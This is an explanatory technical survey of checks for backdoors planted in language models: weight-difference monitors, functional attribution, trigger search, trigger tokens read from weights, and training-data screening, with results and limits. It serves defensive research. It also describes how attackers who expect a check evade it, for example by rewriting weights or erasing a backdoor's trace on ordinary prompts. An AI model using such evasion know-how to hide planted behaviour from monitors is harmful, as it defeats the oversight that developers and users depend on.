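A planted behaviour can leave a model's activations looking normal, so researchers have developed checks that use other information. A defender can compare the model's weights with those of an earlier version, test whether trusted examples account for an output, search for the trigger, or examine the training data before using it. Each check depends on something the defender must already trust, and an attacker may be able to tamper with it.

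### Comparing weights before and after fine-tuning

Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones gives the exact change that fine-tuning made to them. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this difference to choose which directions a monitor should read, so the method needs no examples of the planted behaviour.

For a single weight matrix, the change is ΔW = W_after − W_before. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

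ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction the matrix adds to its output when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. For example, if ΔW turns an input (a, b) into (3b, 4b), it has only one part, with v = (0, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and σ = 5. When b is large, the fine-tuned model shifts its activations along (0.6, 0.8).

The monitor works in four steps:

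1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the two matrices whose outputs go directly into the residual stream.
2. Keep the 20 strongest u directions from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary traffic and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside any of these ranges.

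A backdoor is likely to appear among the strongest directions because every training example that contains the trigger changes the weights in the same way. These changes add up, while those from varied examples partly cancel out.

The false-positive rate falls as the monitor sees more traffic. If n normal prompts arrive in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of scoring highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of scoring lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor skips the last three layers, which leaves 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model, so the limit at 45,000 prompts is about 5%. The measured rates were under 1%, probably because the same unusual prompts set the extremes for many directions.

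### A model poisoned through human feedback

Zhong and Raghunathan compared this approach with activation-based methods on a model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of replies to guide training. The model refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They tested the methods on 313 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and 313 harmless prompts with similar wording.

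Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated the triggered prompts when the calculation included all 313 of them. It failed when the calculation included only 10, for the same reason that spectral signatures work poorly when poisoned examples are rare.

Contrast-pair probes, which had worked well on Anthropic's sleeper agents, also did poorly. One used the difference between a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. Such probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but triggered and untriggered prompts overlapped. One direction from the weight change in an early layer separated the triggered prompts cleanly, whether or not the untriggered prompts were harmful. The comparison somewhat favors the weight-based method, because the researchers showed only one of more than a thousand directions and only two contrast pairs.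 The full monitor has to use all its directions, with no indication of which one matters.

### Detection rates and their exceptions

The full monitor did well in nearly every test. All the models were versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| How the researchers planted the backdoor | Triggered exchanges flagged | False positives on ordinary traffic |
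|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, any of several triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, any of several triggers | 93% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned RLHF, five models | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% detection, a range that excludes the second row. They attribute the low figure to trigger words that were also common in ordinary traffic. But when they trained a new model with rarer trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70% of exchanges, so common words cannot be the whole explanation.

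Detection also depended on how the researchers trained the models. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, often gave incoherent replies, and the monitor flagged only 56% of triggered exchanges for one kind of trigger and 73% for another. After the researchers retrained the models on better data, the monitor flagged 100% and 93%.

For the RLHF models, the researchers also tried measuring only the size of the activation change between the base and fine-tuned models. In one model, this flagged 12% of triggered prompts but 72% of harmful prompts without the trigger. Safety training had also changed the activations, and looking at separate directions can distinguish its effects from the backdoor's in a way that size alone cannot.

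The monitor needs the model's weights from just before fine-tuning. When the researchers applied the same procedure to the fine-tuned weights alone, it caught every triggered exchange in two of the five RLHF models but only 7% in another, with a false-positive rate of about 10%. The base model must also be clean, because subtraction removes any backdoor that was already there from the comparison. The method therefore offers little help against someone who poisoned the pretraining data, unless the developer has a checkpoint from before the poison took effect.

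A backdoor that makes up only a small part of a broad update may also fall outside the 20 strongest directions. For the models that the researchers fully fine-tuned themselves, about half of the training examples contained a trigger. When they analysed OLMo 7B, an open model with public training data, political content made up 2% to 4% of the instruction data they sampled, yet none of their short descriptions of the directions mentioned politics. They suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

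In the published procedure, each flagged input also widens the normal range, so a second attack with the same trigger could pass. This weakness is easier to fix. A developer should keep flagged inputs out of the range until someone has reviewed them.

### Attackers who expect a comparison

Someone who controls the fine-tuning can prepare for these comparisons. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They took the same directions from the weight changes as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor and translated them into words, but did not test the monitor itself. They also translated the average activation difference on ordinary text, which had earlier revealed the themes of narrow fine-tuning, and compared the models' output probabilities.

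One backdoor made the model bring up whales. The table shows how high a whale-related word ranked among about 72,600 candidates. The second column is for a version of the model trained to leave no trace of whales on ordinary prompts.

| What the defender compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trace removed from ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 |
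| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

Training that removes the trace does not necessarily weaken the backdoor. In a related pair of models, the planted behaviour appeared on 80% of triggered prompts with this training and 79% without it.

The weight comparison subtracts one model's weights from another's, which is meaningful only if both models have the same form. An attacker can often rewrite a network in a different form that produces the same outputs, or restrict which weights the training changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that both methods hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two checks. Zhong and Raghunathan note that rewriting a model makes its weights suspiciously different from the base model's, so a simple measure of the total change could expose the rewriting.

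Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls revealed a false detection for a LoRA backdoor that switched off refusal. Refusal-related words ranked high in the weight comparison, but they ranked just as high in the control. The ranking therefore reflected the effect of fine-tuning on refusal and was not evidence that a trigger could switch refusal off.

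### Whether trusted examples explain an output

Keenan and colleagues developed a check that disturbs a model's weights and compares how its outputs change. If two inputs use the same parts of the model, their outputs should change similarly, so an output that changes unlike the output for any trusted example may come from an unusual mechanism. The check needs neither the base model nor the model's activations.

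The check uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model considers an output probable. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Record the model's own output for the input under test.
2. Make many small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to the original values.
3. After each change, measure the loss on the recorded output and on the trusted examples.
4. Compute the correlation between the tested input's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average the results.
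5. Flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 under four changes to the model's weights. A normal input has losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 1.1 under the same changes. These rise and fall with the trusted example's losses, so the correlation is 1. A triggered input with losses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example.

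### The flat-direction argument

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should detect backdoors by distinguishing sharp and flat directions in which the weights can change. Moving the weights in a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, while moving them in a flat direction hardly affects it. They argue that a backdoor must rely mainly on flat directions because it has to leave normal performance intact. Normal inputs rely mainly on sharp directions, so the two kinds of loss should vary independently.

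Under a standard approximation, the covariance between two losses is

covariance ≈ Σ sᵢ gᵢ hᵢ, with sᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and hᵢ measure how fast the two losses change along direction i, λᵢ is the sharpness of that direction, and β and γ are settings that control the random changes. If one loss depends only on sharp directions and the other only on flat ones, every term is zero.

Real losses depend on both sharp and flat directions, and flat directions have larger weights sᵢ because the random changes can move further along them. With one sharp direction (s = 0.1) and one flat direction (s = 1), suppose a trusted example has sensitivities (5, 1), a triggered input (1, 3) and a normal input (5, −1). The trusted example then has a correlation of 0.62 with the triggered input but only 0.43 with the normal input, so the check would rank the normal input as more suspicious. The argument therefore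 also requires normal inputs to have similar sensitivities to one another in the flat directions, or very small ones.

The claim that backdoors must use flat directions is plausible but not certain. A direction is flat if the trusted examples do not depend on it, so the directions behind a legitimate skill that those examples never use may also be flat. A triggered response also shares much of its computation with normal responses, such as the computation that produces grammatical text.

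Keenan and colleagues tested the premises directly only on a small image network with about 12,500 weights. Reaching 90% of the squared sensitivity took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for triggered ones, so the triggered images did depend more on flat directions. Detection can succeed only if a value calculated from the measured quantities exceeds 1, and it was only 1.15. The network also learned the backdoor in a separate stage after its normal training, whereas a data contributor's poison would be mixed in with the clean data. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation assumes a property that large networks lack. The argument is best regarded as a reason to try the method, and evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

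### Results and cost of functional attribution

On BackdoorBench, a collection of backdoored image classifiers, the check had an average defence score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven other defences. The score is

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1)/2

with any negative fall counted as zero. Doing nothing therefore gives 0.5. Measured from there, the check achieved 86% of the possible improvement and its nearest rival 67%. These results come from data in which 5% of the images were poisoned. At 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

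Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detection method its best score. A defender without triggered images could not do this, so performance in practice would probably be lower. The 0.93 is also the best result from three ways of combining the comparisons. The simplest, averaging the correlations, scored 0.89.

On language models, the check had an AUC of at least 0.98 in all eight tests, including the backdoor triggered by meaning that the Mahalanobis detector had missed. Its AUC was 1.00 on a model trained to evade activation-based detection. But that training targeted a Mahalanobis detector, so the result doesn't show how well the check would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

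The planted behaviour in all eight tests was a fixed hostile phrase. Such a phrase may respond to weight changes differently from the varied replies in the trusted set simply because it is short and unusual. A control with harmless fixed replies would help rule this out. A backdoor that gives fluent, detailed answers to harmful requests would be a harder and more realistic test.

The check can still work when a few trusted examples contain a trigger. In one image classifier, its AUC was 0.984 when all the trusted examples were clean. The AUC fell to 0.931 when 5% of them contained the same trigger as the test images, and was 0.983 when 5% contained a different trigger. But the defender must trust both the model's outputs on these examples and how the model reached them. The language-model tests used 313 trusted examples for comparison and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the weight changes.

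The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. On a high-end graphics processor, the check took about 12 seconds per input for a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, checking 100,000 inputs a day would require about 30 such processors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using this check only on the inputs it flags. That makes the amount of computation manageable, but the check then misses any trigger that the monitor misses.

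### Searching for the trigger

A defender can also try to recover the trigger before releasing the model. In Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen benchmark, the auditor has only the weights and a behaviour to look for.

They tested four methods. The simplest, a token look-up, inserts each candidate into about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The other three use gradients, which indicate how changing the input would affect the model, to search for text that produces the behaviour.

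The token look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17. The gradient methods never recovered it and instead found generic jailbreaks, which satisfy the search equally well. Finding text that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger.

The look-up relied on information that a real auditor would lack. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor could try every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. Testing even the 24,000 candidates takes 3.6 million replies per model.

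False detection rates varied too much between models to summarize with a single figure. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced harmful compliance on 53% of prompts. In a version of Qwen3-4B that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label. The trigger ranked first in that test, but an auditor would have had no good reason to pick it out when almost every other candidate also changed the label. In another Qwen test, the trigger ranked 345th.

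To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal depends on the input and the weights together. Let B be an activation's position along the refusal direction, x the input and θ the weights in the last few layers. They computed

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

and took its largest singular value, which measures the strongest such dependence. If adding a candidate sharply reduces this value, the candidate may have bypassed the refusal mechanism. For other behaviours, the direction for that behaviour replaces the refusal direction.

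The filter kept candidates that produced the behaviour on at least 30% of prompts and reduced the value to 80% or less of its level without the candidate. It removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the method description gives the limit as 70%, so the researchers may have relaxed it after seeing the results. The filter needs testing on new models with the limit fixed in advance.

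An auditor may not need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. In one model with a backdoor tied to a politician's name, other politicians' names also produced the behaviour, on up to 97% of prompts. A search by topic could expose a backdoor like this even if the list of names tested omitted the original.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A defender who has the base model may be able to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning's change to the early-layer weights acts on it. The raw ranking was almost useless, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens whatever its purpose. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Comparing each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned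 models removed this common pattern.

The highest-ranked token was then part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. The result is more convincing because Khilar finalized the procedure before creating these backdoors, but the task was artificial.

Two attackers who knew how the check worked each reduced trigger recovery to zero. The first did so in all 16 models tested, and the backdoor still worked every time in at least eight of them. The second did so in eight models without weakening the backdoor or reducing the models' normal accuracy. In each of those eight, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places the check reads, but it no longer did after the check combined its readings. A better way of combining them might recover the trigger, though an attacker could then prepare for that version too.

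### Screening the training data

The remaining kind of check examines training data before the model is trained on it. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are directions in activation space that represent character traits, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Projecting training examples onto one of these vectors predicts how fine-tuning on them will change the trait.

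In the two-number example, suppose the trait's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the reply in a training example produces an average activation of (4, 6), and the reply the model would have written itself produces (1, 2). Their positions along the direction are 7.2 and 2.2, so the training reply is 5 further in the direction of the trait than the model's own. A developer can average such differences to assess a whole dataset, or rank examples by them to find those most worth removing.

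The ranking matters more against a data contributor, whose few documents would hardly affect the average. False positives also do less harm in data screening than in monitoring. Suppose a dataset of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a screen catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Removing everything flagged would remove about 10,000 harmless documents and leave 25 poisoned ones. The pretraining attack of Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, so even a screen that caught 60% of the 250 might have prevented it. An attacker could respond by contributing more documents.

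Such a screen would work only if the poisoned documents stood out along a direction the developer had thought to check. The backdoor in that attack produced gibberish, which might not show up along a direction for flattery or harmfulness. Disguised fine-tuning data could also pass the screen, because the original model may not yet represent the hidden content as harmful.

The prediction can also be wrong because the data alone does not determine what a model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data from the same starting weights did not. A score based only on the data and the original model would be the same for both runs, so it could not have predicted both results correctly. Developers should therefore test a screen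 with the training method they intend to use.

A language model can also predict a dataset's effects from its text, without predefined directions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) prompts a judge model to list the changes that fine-tuning would most likely cause, including changes on unrelated prompts. This could identify traits for which nobody has a direction, but only if the judge detects the relevant pattern in the text.

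### What each check must trust

For each check, the table shows what the defender must trust and whether researchers have tested the check against an attacker who knows how it works.

| Check | What the defender must trust | Tested against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | The base model, and that the calibration traffic contains few or no triggers | The directions failed; the full monitor has apparently not been tested |
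| Functional attribution | Examples on which the model behaves normally for normal reasons | No, only against a model trained to evade a different detector |
| Token look-up | The list of behaviours to look for, the candidate list and the judge that scores replies | Apparently not |
| Trigger tokens read from weights | The base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | Yes, and two attackers defeated it |
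| Data screening | The model and directions used for scoring, and that the data is complete | Apparently not |

The weight-based methods look weakest in this table partly because researchers have tried hardest to break them. Untested checks are not necessarily stronger than the ones attackers have defeated.

The best check depends on who the attacker might be. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, and can screen the data. Its customers cannot use one known evasion, which is to rewrite the finished model to disrupt the comparison. A developer worried about poisoned web pages can screen the documents but may have no clean base model to compare against.

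Someone who downloads a model from an unknown supplier has the fewest options. If the supplier names a public base model, the user can compare the two models' weights, but the supplier could have prepared the weights to defeat that comparison. Functional attribution and the token look-up don't need the base model, but functional attribution can catch a trigger only when it appears in an input, and the look-up can find only triggers on its candidate list.

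Combining checks helps most when no single method of attack can defeat them all. In experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the methods that hid a backdoor from the weight comparison left it visible to the activation and output comparisons. Removing the backdoor's trace from ordinary text hid it from those two comparisons but left it visible to the weight comparison. Running both kinds of comparison would have caught an attacker who used either approach, though perhaps not one who combined them.
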